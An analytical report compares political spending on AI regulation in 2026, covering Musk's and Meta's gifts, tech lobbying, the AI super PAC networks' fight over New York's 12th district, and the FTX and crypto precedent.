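The $158 million went to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates. Another $76 million went to Musk's America PAC, which sends people door to door to persuade Republicans to vote. He also gave $10 million to a group supporting Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. That leaves about $32 million for other recipients.

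Musk's gifts began the month after SpaceX listed on the stock market at a value of $1.77 trillion, but the listing did not necessarily pay for them. He could already sell shares in his car company Tesla, which has been on the stock market since 2010. SpaceX shares also lost all their early gains between mid-June and early August, so part of his fortune was shrinking when he started to give.

Politics explains the timing better. In May 2025 Musk said he had "done enough" political spending, and he fell out with Donald Trump around the same time. The two later reconciled, and by the summer of 2026 Republicans feared heavy losses in the midterms.

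Musk's giving also did not keep up with his wealth. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, about 0.1% of his fortune of roughly $250 billion at the time. In October 2026 Forbes put his wealth at just over $1 trillion, so the $276 million counted for 2026 was about 0.03% of his fortune. That figure leaves out anything he gave before July or after mid-October, but he would have had to give about $1 billion to match his 2024 rate.

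A crash in AI shares would therefore not necessarily stop Musk's political giving. If he lost nine-tenths of his fortune, the same $276 million would be about 0.28% of what was left. Greg Brockman and his wife gave that fraction of his OpenAI stake to two super PACs in 2025.

### Musk's views on AI regulation

Musk has called for AI regulation for longer than most executives in the industry. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, for AI safety research. Two years later he told American governors that AI threatened human civilization and that they should regulate it before a disaster happened. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training more powerful models for six months. In 2024 he said California should probably pass Scott Wiener's AI safety bill.

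These positions would put him on the safety side, but at the end of 2025 his company xAI sued California over a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The law deals with transparency, not catastrophic risks, so Musk could oppose it and still want safety rules.

Musk's gifts are hard to assign to either side because Republicans disagree about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the industry supported, from the budget bill. A Republican majority in the Senate therefore does not guarantee a majority for light regulation. But Trump has signed an executive order against state AI laws, and a Democratic Congress would be more likely to resist it.

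Musk probably would have given similar sums without an AI company. In 2024 xAI was a small part of his fortune, and he gave about as much that year as in 2026. His money is excluded from the industry's total under the same rule that excludes the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. His gifts are also larger than Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total for the industry, so that total cannot include them either.

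### Meta's super PACs

Meta's political money is more clearly connected to AI policy. The company put $65 million into super PACs to support AI-friendly state politicians, then took back $25 million in the summer of 2026 (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

| Super PAC | Given by Meta | Refunded in July and August 2026 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
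| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| Total | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

Meta has two more super PACs, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. They presumably get their money from the American Technology Excellence Project, since the two gifts in the table already add up to $65 million. Meta's spending in 2026 began in Texas and Illinois and concentrated on states that were considering AI laws or a halt to new data centers. A campaign for a state legislature usually costs far less than one for Congress, so $40 million can have a large effect on state races.

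The California committee spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor. Anthropic employees also gave to Becerra, so donors who disagree about AI regulation can support the same candidate. AI is one of many issues in a governor's race, so supporting a candidate is weak evidence of what AI regulation a donor wants.

In 2024 Meta got about 98% of its revenue from advertising and made a profit of about $62 billion, or $65 million about every nine hours. Its gifts are therefore mostly base money. A crash might even leave Meta with more cash for a time, if it responded by building fewer data centers.

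Meta's reason for giving, however, depends on AI. If AI stalled, states would probably write fewer laws about it and Meta would have less to oppose. AI progress can therefore increase the industry's political money by making regulation more likely, even when the donor's wealth comes from other sources.

The refunds also had little to do with wealth. A spokesperson called them "adjustments" and declined to explain further. In June, Brockman canceled his second gift to Leading the Future. Two of the industry's largest sources of political money therefore pulled back within about three months, although both could easily have paid.

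### Federal lobbying

Companies also pay lobbyists to persuade legislators and officials directly. US law doesn't limit this spending but requires companies to report it every quarter. Meta spent more on federal lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). It still ranked first among the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

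| Company | Whole of 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | A later quarter, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.5 million | $5.9 million (July to September) |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.6 million | $4.4 million (January to March) |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | $3.4 million | $3.6 million (April to June) |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.7 million (April to June) |
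| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.4 million | $1.3 million (April to June) |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $0.9 million | $1.2 million (April to June) |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $0.8 million | $2.0 million (April to June) |

The late 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and most of the spring 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Other counts differ. For example, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts Alphabet's spring spending at $5.3 million, perhaps because it includes more of Alphabet's companies.

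Lobbying spending by the two leading AI developers has grown quickly, but less than their valuations. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). This was a 4.4-fold increase, while its valuation rose about sixfold. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose 1.8-fold, to $1 million, and its valuation about 2.8-fold. Anthropic's spending rose another 26% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), but its valuation grew about 2.5-fold between February and May.

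The older companies hardly raised their lobbying budgets. Stan put the combined lobbying spending of seven large technology companies at $21.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly the same as in the first. Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less on lobbying in 2025 than in 2024, during the AI boom. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic, so they too became richer as its value rose, but their lobbying budgets were already tiny compared with their profits.

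Nvidia is the best example of a company that spent more because it wanted something from the government. Its lobbying budget grew more than sevenfold, from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, while its share price rose by only about 40%. That year, Nvidia was trying to end a ban on selling its most advanced chips to China. Trump relaxed the ban in July and lifted it in December. By the spring of 2026, Nvidia was spending about a third less per quarter on lobbying than at its peak in the third quarter of 2025.

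In 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, after which its models went offline. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. These conflicts probably explain the increase better than its valuation does, although a poorer company might not have been able to afford so many lobbyists.

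The growth continued in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying than a year earlier. POGO's total of $7.5 million is not comparable with the table, because its figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the other sources add up to $4.4 million.

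Only part of this lobbying concerns AI. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety and privacy, and Microsoft's on taxes and trade. But companies outside the technology industry also pay for lobbying on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* calculated that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, considerably more than the seven companies in the table spent on all subjects.

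### The ratio under narrow and wide definitions

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, given Public First's roughly $100 million, but how large an exaggeration depends on which money counts as the industry's.

The table counts Anthropic's money on the safety side. Its first row covers traceable gifts to the two AI networks, and each later row adds another kind of money. Lobbying by the six companies other than Anthropic comes to about $112 million over 18 months, assuming they kept spending at their 2025 pace through June 2026. Anthropic spent about $7 million on lobbying over the same period.

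| Money counted | Industry side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two AI super PAC networks and their nonprofits | $76 million | $63 million | 1.2 |
| Meta's super PACs, after refunds | $116 million | $63 million | 1.8 |
| Federal lobbying | $228 million | $70 million | 3.3 |
| Musk's and the Brockmans' gifts to Republican groups | $529 million | $70 million | 7.6 |

With the networks' announced totals, again without the Brockmans' withheld gift, the ratios would be 1.2, 1.6, 2.5 and 5.3.

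The wider counts probably overstate the industry's advantage. The lobbying row counts all lobbying by the six companies as opposition to strict AI rules, including their work on taxes and children's safety, and it leaves out lobbying by safety nonprofits. The last row includes gifts to a political party only on the industry side. If Dustin Moskovitz repeated his $38 million gift to the Democrats' 2024 presidential campaign, counting it the same way for the safety side would lower the ratio from 7.6 to 4.9.

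The narrow ratio of 1.2 is the best measure of whether the two sides' funds grow together, because donors gave that money specifically to influence AI policy. It also suits a candidate for Congress assessing the AI networks' money, although Anthropic's $40 million cannot pay for elections. For a state legislator with an AI bill, a more useful ratio would include Meta's super PACs, which were set up for state politics. Lobbying also matters to a member of Congress negotiating a federal law, because the companies' lobbyists keep working after the election. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six of the large companies in spring 2026, about three for every five members of Congress.

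Musk's money belongs only in a comparison of how much AI company owners spend on politics for any purpose. That comparison is useful to someone worried about the power of very rich people, but not very useful for judging support for a particular AI law.

The wide definition also makes the industry's money less dependent on AI share values. In the row that includes lobbying, about $140 million of the industry's $228 million comes from Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. AI contributes to these companies' profits, but they also sell advertising, goods, software and computing power, and were highly profitable before the boom. They could also give far more than they do. If a proposed law worried Meta enough, it alone could replace all the traceable gifts to Leading the Future with about eleven hours of its 2024 profit.

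## New York's 12th district and the November 2026 elections: money raised against money used

Leading the Future had raised more money than Public First by June 2026, when Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district chose their candidate. But Public First spent nearly twice as much in the district, which covers part of Manhattan. The race became the most expensive contest between the two networks.

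### Why both networks chose Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, wanted to succeed the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. The district is safely Democratic, so the winner of the party's June primary could expect to win in November. Bores had written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, he recounts a call in November 2025 telling him that an AI super PAC had made him its main target (Bores, 2026).

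Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded New York legislators to reduce its penalties and weaken its reporting duties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reported that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that his main rival, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act and wanted a moratorium on new data centers. Even so, the network spent nothing against Lasher.

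Leading the Future had little reason to prefer Lasher if it only wanted a friendlier vote in Congress. Its choice makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, gave this explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In his view, Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect an attack if they led on AI regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

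The warning brought Bores new donors. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million to support him. According to Fortune, Larsen said he got involved because of what he called OpenAI's threats.

Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came a close second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

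### The published spending figures

News reports give different totals for the race, mostly because they count different groups. All the totals cover *independent expenditures*, money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign.

| Published figure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| About $8 million against Bores (Rogelberg) | Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm |
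| About $19 million for Bores (Rogelberg) | Public First's Democratic arm and other groups that favor safeguards |
| About $15 million for Bores (Stan) | Public First's network only |
| $21.3 million for and against (Sledge) | The two networks, without the other groups |
| $27 million for and against (Rogelberg) | All the groups on both sides |

The $19 million came from three committees, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, spent $13 million of it. The other $6 million probably came from You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, which Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* listed among Bores's supporters in early June. Jenkins also mentions $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance, which entered the race late.

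Citation Needed counts $13.2 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores, while Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* counts $15.03 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million fits the lower count plus Think Big's roughly $8.1 million, and Stan's figure of about $15 million fits the higher count.

Both trackers use federal filings, and both took their counts months after the primary, so later spending cannot explain why their figures differ. They may treat amended filings differently. Transformer's software replaces a report whenever the committee files an amended version, according to its *About This Tracker*. If Transformer's figure is right, the safety side as a whole spent about $21 million rather than $19 million. The ratio of industry to safety spending in the district is about 0.4 with either total.

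### How the safety side overtook the industry

Leading the Future's network outspent Public First's in the district until the last two weeks of the campaign.

| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $0.45 million | 2.4 |
| March | $1.9 million | $0.6 million | 3.2 |
| June 9–10 | $6.6 million | $3.9 million | 1.7 |
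| Final | $8.2 million | $15.0 million | 0.5 |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Government, and the March figures from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The June figures are the running totals that Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) and Think Big (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission. The final figures come from Transformer's pages on the two committees, including Transformer's *Think Big*. Using Citation Needed's lower count for Jobs and Democracy PAC would make the final ratio 0.6.

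Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $11 million in the last two weeks, or about $9 million on the lower count, while Think Big spent $1.6 million. Leading the Future could have matched that late spending, since its lead committee still had $31.5 million a week after the vote. Its leaders may have thought that Bores was already losing, or that more attacks would only bring him more attention and donors, but they have not explained the decision.

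The two networks' bank balances did not predict the result. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs held about $2.1 million in total, according to Axios, a fifteenth of the amount in Leading the Future's lead account. But most of Public First's money was in its nonprofit, which does not publish its balance, so an opponent could not tell from federal filings how much more Public First could spend on a race.

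### From money raised to money spent in one district

The amount that a network spends in a district is the product of three numbers:

*money spent in the district = money raised × fraction spent on elections × district's share of election spending*

A network with less money can therefore outspend a richer one in a given race by spending a larger share of its fund or by concentrating it on fewer races. The table applies the formula to both networks over the whole campaign. It uses the announced fundraising totals from late July, excluding the gift that the Brockmans withheld from Leading the Future. Election spending means independent expenditures in federal races.

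| | Leading the Future | Public First | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $115 million | $100 million | 1.2 |
| Fraction spent on federal elections | 32% | 26% | 1.2 |
| Money spent on federal elections | $37.3 million | $26.4 million | 1.4 |
| Share spent in New York's 12th district | 22% | 57% | 0.4 |
| Money spent in the district | $8.2 million | $15.0 million | 0.5 |

The figure for Leading the Future's election spending is Citation Needed's November total. The figure for Public First is the sum of the December figures for its two party arms, including $7.9 million for the Republican arm, from Transformer's page *Defending Our Values PAC*.

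Public First overcame its disadvantage by concentrating its money. It put well over half of its election spending into Bores's campaign, while Leading the Future spread its own across 50 races. Public First also used a smaller fraction of its fund on elections, mainly because it could not spend Anthropic's $40 million on them. It spent 44% of the remaining $60 million or so on elections. The industry network had 1.9 times that remaining amount to spend, but spent only about half as much as Public First in the district.

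The gap in funds was larger at the time of the primary. Before Anthropic's second gift in July, Leading the Future had raised about 1.4 times as much as Public First. The gap in spending on all federal races was smaller. Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million and Public First $20.8 million, a ratio of 1.2, according to a July count in Citation Needed's *Networks*. Public First then spent much less than its rival in the second half of the year, which raised the spending ratio to 1.4.

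Smaller groups also affect the ratio. Stan reported, citing Citation Needed's tracker, that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent about $37 million of that, which leaves about $42 million. If all of the remainder came from groups that favor safeguards, the ratio of industry to safety spending was 0.9. With Curi's figure of about $50 million in safety spending by mid-October, it would be 0.7. The industry side probably had more money than the safety side but spent less of it on federal elections.

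These totals leave out state races. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida and spent $800,000 on a candidate for governor of Kansas, according to Jenkins. Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws. Since both sides' money helped Donalds, subtracting one side's spending from the other's would not measure anything useful in his race.

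### Spending after the primaries

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it in Bores's district. By late October they had spent $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Even without the $21.3 million spent for and against Bores, their primary spending was more than three times their general election spending.

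The AI super PACs also avoided most of the races that might decide which party controlled Congress. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That would be about $3 million if the 5% is a share of the roughly $59 million the two networks had spent by then. According to Stan, Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, again mostly in safe seats.

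South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had mocked her as "Data Center Darline". More than half of the money came from Building the Future, the network's committee for supporters of data centers. Transformer's *Building the Future* lists $2.51 million in spending by that committee, all for Graham.

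The $4.8 million exceeds the $3 million that the 5% figure implies for all contested races. Much of it may have come in the last week, or Sledge's ratings may not have counted South Carolina as contested. So the final share of spending in contested races was probably higher than 5%, though still small.

Observers told Sledge that public hostility to AI, especially over data centers and job losses, was one explanation for the low spending. But the groups had other reasons to spend less in the autumn. A few million dollars makes more difference in a primary, where turnout is low and the candidates belong to the same party. In a close general election, both parties spend heavily, and a group that wants allies in both risks making an enemy of one. Safe seats are also a reasonable investment, because the winner often stays in Congress for years. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that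 the aim may have been to gain a few allies who could stop regulation. Hostility probably reduced the spending, but the drop after the primaries doesn't measure its effect.

### What the results show about the effect of money

Both networks' candidates won most of their primaries, but this is weak evidence that the money helped them. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and two had not yet faced one. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's, according to CNBC. Kovacevich pointed out that these groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

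Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries often lost in the Illinois primaries in March. But Jesse Jackson Jr., who ran there, was the only candidate supported by Leading the Future to lose a primary by July. In November, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. Republicans generally did badly in that election, so these losses do not show that AI money hurt them.

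Counting wins also doesn't show whether the money served its purpose. Citation Needed's *Elections* usually records a goal as achieved if a candidate the group supported won or one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future achieved its goal in New York. Yet Lasher promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company.

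Nobody can say whether the two AI networks' money helped Bores, hurt him or made no difference, because so many things influenced the election. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race and that the backlash nearly carried him to victory. In March, each network shared polls with Transformer that suggested its own advertisements were working, but the two networks' polls gave very different results. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million behind Lasher, who was the favorite before the vote.

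A comparison of all 68 seats would not settle the question either, because the groups chose where to spend. Public First spent the most on Bores, when he was under attack and might lose, and he lost. An analyst who only compared spending with results might conclude that the group's help lost candidates votes. A fair test would need similar races in which chance decided who got the money, and no such experiment exists.

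The effect of the warning on other legislators is even harder to measure, since a politician who drops an AI bill out of fear has no reason to say so. Bores thought the attacks would deter others, but the few visible cases suggest otherwise. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary after criticizing AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. Public First's Brad Carson told CNBC in July that members of Congress were introducing more AI bills as concern grew about powerful models such as Claude Fable.

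## Crypto and FTX: what a boom and a crash did to political money

AI shares have had bad weeks but no long crash, so the best evidence of how one would affect political money comes from cryptocurrency. Bitcoin fell 77%, from about $69,000 in November 2021 to about $16,000 a year later. Before the crash, the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded both election campaigns and research on global catastrophes. His donations never resumed after it. Crypto companies then set up Fairshake, the super PAC that Leading the Future copied, and soon gave far more than they had during the boom.

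### Bankman-Fried's gifts and promises

Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a crypto exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism and said he had gone into business to earn money to give away. At the start of 2022 he was worth around $24 billion, according to BeInCrypto (2022).

That January, a political strategist set up Protect Our Future, a committee that supported candidates who would work to prevent pandemics. Bankman-Fried supplied $23 million of its first $28 million, according to FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). The committee did not campaign on AI, so its funds were not strictly safety-side money. But they came from the same movement, and they show the risk to a cause of relying on one volatile fortune.

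The committee spent 40% of its money on one Democratic House primary in Oregon. It spent $10.5 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer from the effective altruism movement, and $0.9 million attacking his main opponent, Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week (2022) called this a record for one committee in a House primary. The newspaper also found that another $846,000 had passed through a super PAC that was supposed to support Asian Americans, and voters could not learn its source until after the primary. Flynn lost by about two to one. Outside groups had spent $14 million for him, or more than $1,200 per vote, according to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022).

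Bankman-Fried's disclosed political gifts for the 2022 elections totaled $39.8 million, which made him the Democrats' second-largest individual donor, according to Fortune (2022). That was about 0.17% of his fortune at the start of the year. Greg Brockman and his wife later gave Leading the Future a similar share, equal to 0.14% of Brockman's OpenAI stake. Bankman-Fried also gave millions to Republicans through groups that do not disclose their donors.

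His charitable plans were larger. The FTX Future Fund, which he launched in February 2022, supported work on humanity's long-term prospects. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by September 1.

The largest political sum was promised but never spent. In May 2022, Bankman-Fried guessed that he would spend "north of $100 million" on the 2024 elections and accepted $1 billion as a "soft ceiling", according to The Block's *FTX CEO says he could spend 'north of $100 million'* (2022). In October he called this a "dumb quote" and told Politico that once a donor has given voters a message, there is not much more to do, as CoinDesk (2022) reported. At the time, FTX was still operating and he was worth about $16 billion on paper. A safety group that had planned around the $1 billion would have lost it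 a month before the collapse.

### Falling prices and fraud

Judging by the dates, the crypto market's fall does not seem to have caused the loss of Bankman-Fried's money, even though prices had been falling for a year when FTX failed.

| Date | Bitcoin price | Bankman-Fried's estimated fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the boom | About $69,000 | $26 billion |
| Early November 2022 | About $21,000 | Almost $16 billion |
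| November 11, 2022 | About $17,000 | Zero |

The estimates of his fortune come from Bloomberg's *Bankman-Fried’s Assets Plummet From $16 Billion to Zero in Days* (2022). Bitcoin's fall of about 70% by early November had cost him roughly 40% of his fortune. He lost the rest in a week, when FTX could not return its customers' deposits. If the $16 billion had been real, it could have paid for everything the Future Fund had awarded by September a hundred times over.

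Falling prices also did not stop Bankman-Fried's political gifts. He had lost half his net worth by May 12, according to *Billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried has lost half his net worth in 2022* (Locke, 2022), but he made his $1 billion remark later that month. Protect Our Future received another $4 million in June. After that it took in less than $400,000, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*. The timing of the elections explains this drop better than falling prices do, because the primaries were mostly over by then and the committee had no plans for the general election.

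Nothing was left after the crash because Bankman-Fried had committed fraud. He had FTX's software altered so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited sums, and he gave investors inflated revenue and profit figures, according to the Department of Justice. The judge who sentenced him to 25 years in prison found that he had defrauded customers of $8 billion. Good Morning America reported that some of their money had gone into political contributions.

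The effects of the fraud and the market fall cannot be separated completely. The $16 billion estimate relied partly on share prices that investors had agreed to based on false accounts, so his real fortune was smaller by an unknown amount. The market fall also probably exposed the fraud. If crypto had kept rising, customers might not have rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the missing money could have stayed hidden for longer. But an honest owner of the same assets would still have been rich after the fall.

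Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety donor who tied his yearly giving to the price of ether, was such an owner. At ether's lowest price in 2022, about $900, his promise came to roughly $18 million, compared with $42 million in 2024. The crash reduced the sum for a while but did not end his giving.

Groups that had counted on Bankman-Fried's money did not recover in the same way. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy and wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had committed to. The news organization ProPublica, which had a grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations, learned that payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold.

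Some recipients also had to give money back. Creditors of a bankrupt company can often reclaim gifts it made while it could not pay its debts, because the recipients gave nothing of equal value in return. FTX's new managers asked politicians and political committees to return their donations. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organizations, agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

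When crypto prices recovered, the gains went to FTX's creditors. FTX had also bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares before it failed, and its bankruptcy managers sold them in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion. The shares had risen with AI progress, as a mission hedge is meant to, but by then they no longer belonged to a donor who cared about AI risk.

### Fairshake's rise after the crash

Seventeen of the richest people in crypto lost a combined $116 billion in the 2022 crash, and ten of them stopped being billionaires, according to Forbes figures reported by BeInCrypto. Yet Fairshake started in late 2023, about a year after FTX failed, and by December it and two affiliated super PACs had announced $78 million in funding. Bitcoin's price was then about $42,000, still well below its 2021 peak.

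Three donors paid for most of it: Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange; Ripple, the company behind the cryptocurrency XRP; and Andreessen Horowitz, which later became Leading the Future's main donor. By August 2024, crypto companies had supplied 48% of the money corporations gave to influence that year's federal elections, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen reported in Axios' *Crypto is dominating corporate election spending* (2024).

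Fairshake and its two affiliated committees received about $200 million in 2023 and 2024, judging by the $133 million they spent on campaigns and the $67 million they had left in FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025). Their receipts in the same table add up to $358 million, but that sum counts money again when Fairshake passes it to an affiliate. DL News' *Why crypto’s Fairshake super PAC has raised 20% less money* found that gifts from Andreessen Horowitz also appeared more than once, as in Leading the Future's filings, and that a gift in cryptocurrency appeared again when Fairshake sold it.

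Fairshake and its affiliates entered 2026 with even more, holding $193 million in cash in January, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). They then spent $154.5 million, 16% more than in 2024, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. The same page lists $67.4 million in remaining cash, but subtracting their spending from the January balance leaves closer to $40 million, so some bills may still have been unpaid.

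Rebuilding the fund did not guarantee political success. Fairshake helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, but he won in 2026 even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that about half of Fairshake's 2026 spending supported losing candidates or opposed winning ones. In September the Senate had also blocked the Clarity Act, the crypto industry's main bill, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

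### Whether the money followed prices or regulation

The table compares the industry's gifts with rounded market prices. The December 2024 price is calculated from Coinbase's gift of 236.2 bitcoins, which Fairshake valued at $23 million.

| Date | Bitcoin price | Crypto industry's political money |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $69,000, a record | Companies gave about $10 million for the 2020 and 2022 elections combined |
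| November 2022 | $16,000 | FTX had failed |
| December 2023 | $42,000 | Fairshake's network announced $78 million |
| May 2024 | $68,000 | Fairshake reported $85 million for the month |
| December 2024 | $97,000 | Coinbase gave $23 million |
| January 2025 | $105,000 | Ripple gave $23.5 million |
| March to October 2025 | $75,000 to $126,000 | Coinbase gave $41 million and Ripple $25 million |
| December 2025 | $90,000 | Andreessen Horowitz gave $24 million |

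The best comparison is between 2021 and 2024, because Bitcoin's price was about the same in both years. Crypto companies gave $119 million for the 2024 elections by the end of June, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024). The Hill put their total for three election cycles at $129 million, which leaves about $10 million for the two earlier ones. These counts exclude gifts from individuals. Adding Bankman-Fried's $39.8 million brings the earlier figure to about $50 million, less than half of what companies alone gave for the 2024 elections.

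The danger from regulators had grown. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange. Losing the case could have ended much of Coinbase's American business. Fairshake launched a few months later.

The timing of Coinbase's gift is popular but weak evidence for this explanation. Coinbase announced the $25 million gift on June 3, 2024, days after President Joe Biden vetoed a crypto bill, Fortune (2024) reported. But Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz had each announced $25 million before the veto. Fairshake's *FEC Form 3X* (2024) also shows $85 million in contributions for May, which is hard to reach without Coinbase's gift. Coinbase therefore probably paid by May 31, the day of the veto. The White House had threatened a veto weeks earlier, so the gift may still have been a response to Biden's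 policy, though not to the veto itself.

Lawsuits do not fully explain the crypto industry's political giving. The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, but there was no fund like Fairshake for the 2022 elections. In February 2025, the SEC under Donald Trump dropped its case against Coinbase, and Coinbase gave $41 million over the next eight months. If companies gave only when regulators took action against them, Coinbase's gifts should have shrunk.

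White suggests in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (2026) that the industry gave because it had friendly regulators but no law to bind future ones, and feared that Democrats would retake Congress and undo its gains. Until Congress settled the rules, Coinbase could have as much reason to give under a friendly government as under a hostile one. Crypto prices probably affected how much companies could afford to give, but what they wanted from the government better explains why they gave at all.

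Andreessen Horowitz's gifts also fit this reading. The firm gave crypto groups $47 million for 2024 but $24 million for 2026, although Bitcoin's price had risen. AI regulation had become a bigger concern, and the firm gave Leading the Future $50 million over the same period. Both industries' funds may therefore come from one political budget, in which case a crash in AI shares could also reduce crypto's funds.

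Fairshake's donors stopped making large gifts once it had plenty of money, as Leading the Future's donors did. The tracker lists no gift of $1 million or more in 2026, and at the end of July the lead committee still had $113 million, according to Legis1 (2026). Large gifts did not resume after the Senate rejected the Clarity Act in September.

### Why the industry replaced the money and the cause did not

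Bankman-Fried was the crypto industry's most prominent political donor as well as a funder of causes that effective altruists supported, so his fall took money from both. *Protect Our Future's crypto politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether his pandemic committee had been serving crypto interests. The crypto industry replaced him within about a year, and Fortune (2024) described the rest of the sector as having stepped up once he was gone. The causes that effective altruists supported had no comparable political fund until Public First appeared in November 2025, three years after the collapse. Its money came mainly from Anthropic's new fortune.

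Both committees relied on very few donors, so the number of donors alone doesn't explain the difference. Bankman-Fried gave 82% of Protect Our Future's early money, and three companies and their staff gave almost 84% of Fairshake's money through June 2024, according to DL News. But each of the three companies had its own income and its own reason to give. Fairshake had more money in 2026 than before, even though it lost some donors. These included Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who had given it $5 million in 2024 and now put more than $21 million into a committee that supported Trump.

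Coinbase could also afford to give. Its revenue fell from $7.8 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2023, but a $25 million gift was less than 1% of even the lower figure. Such a gift was a business expense that might save the company from being shut down. A person who wants to prevent pandemics has no business to protect and loses nothing commercially by waiting for another rich donor.

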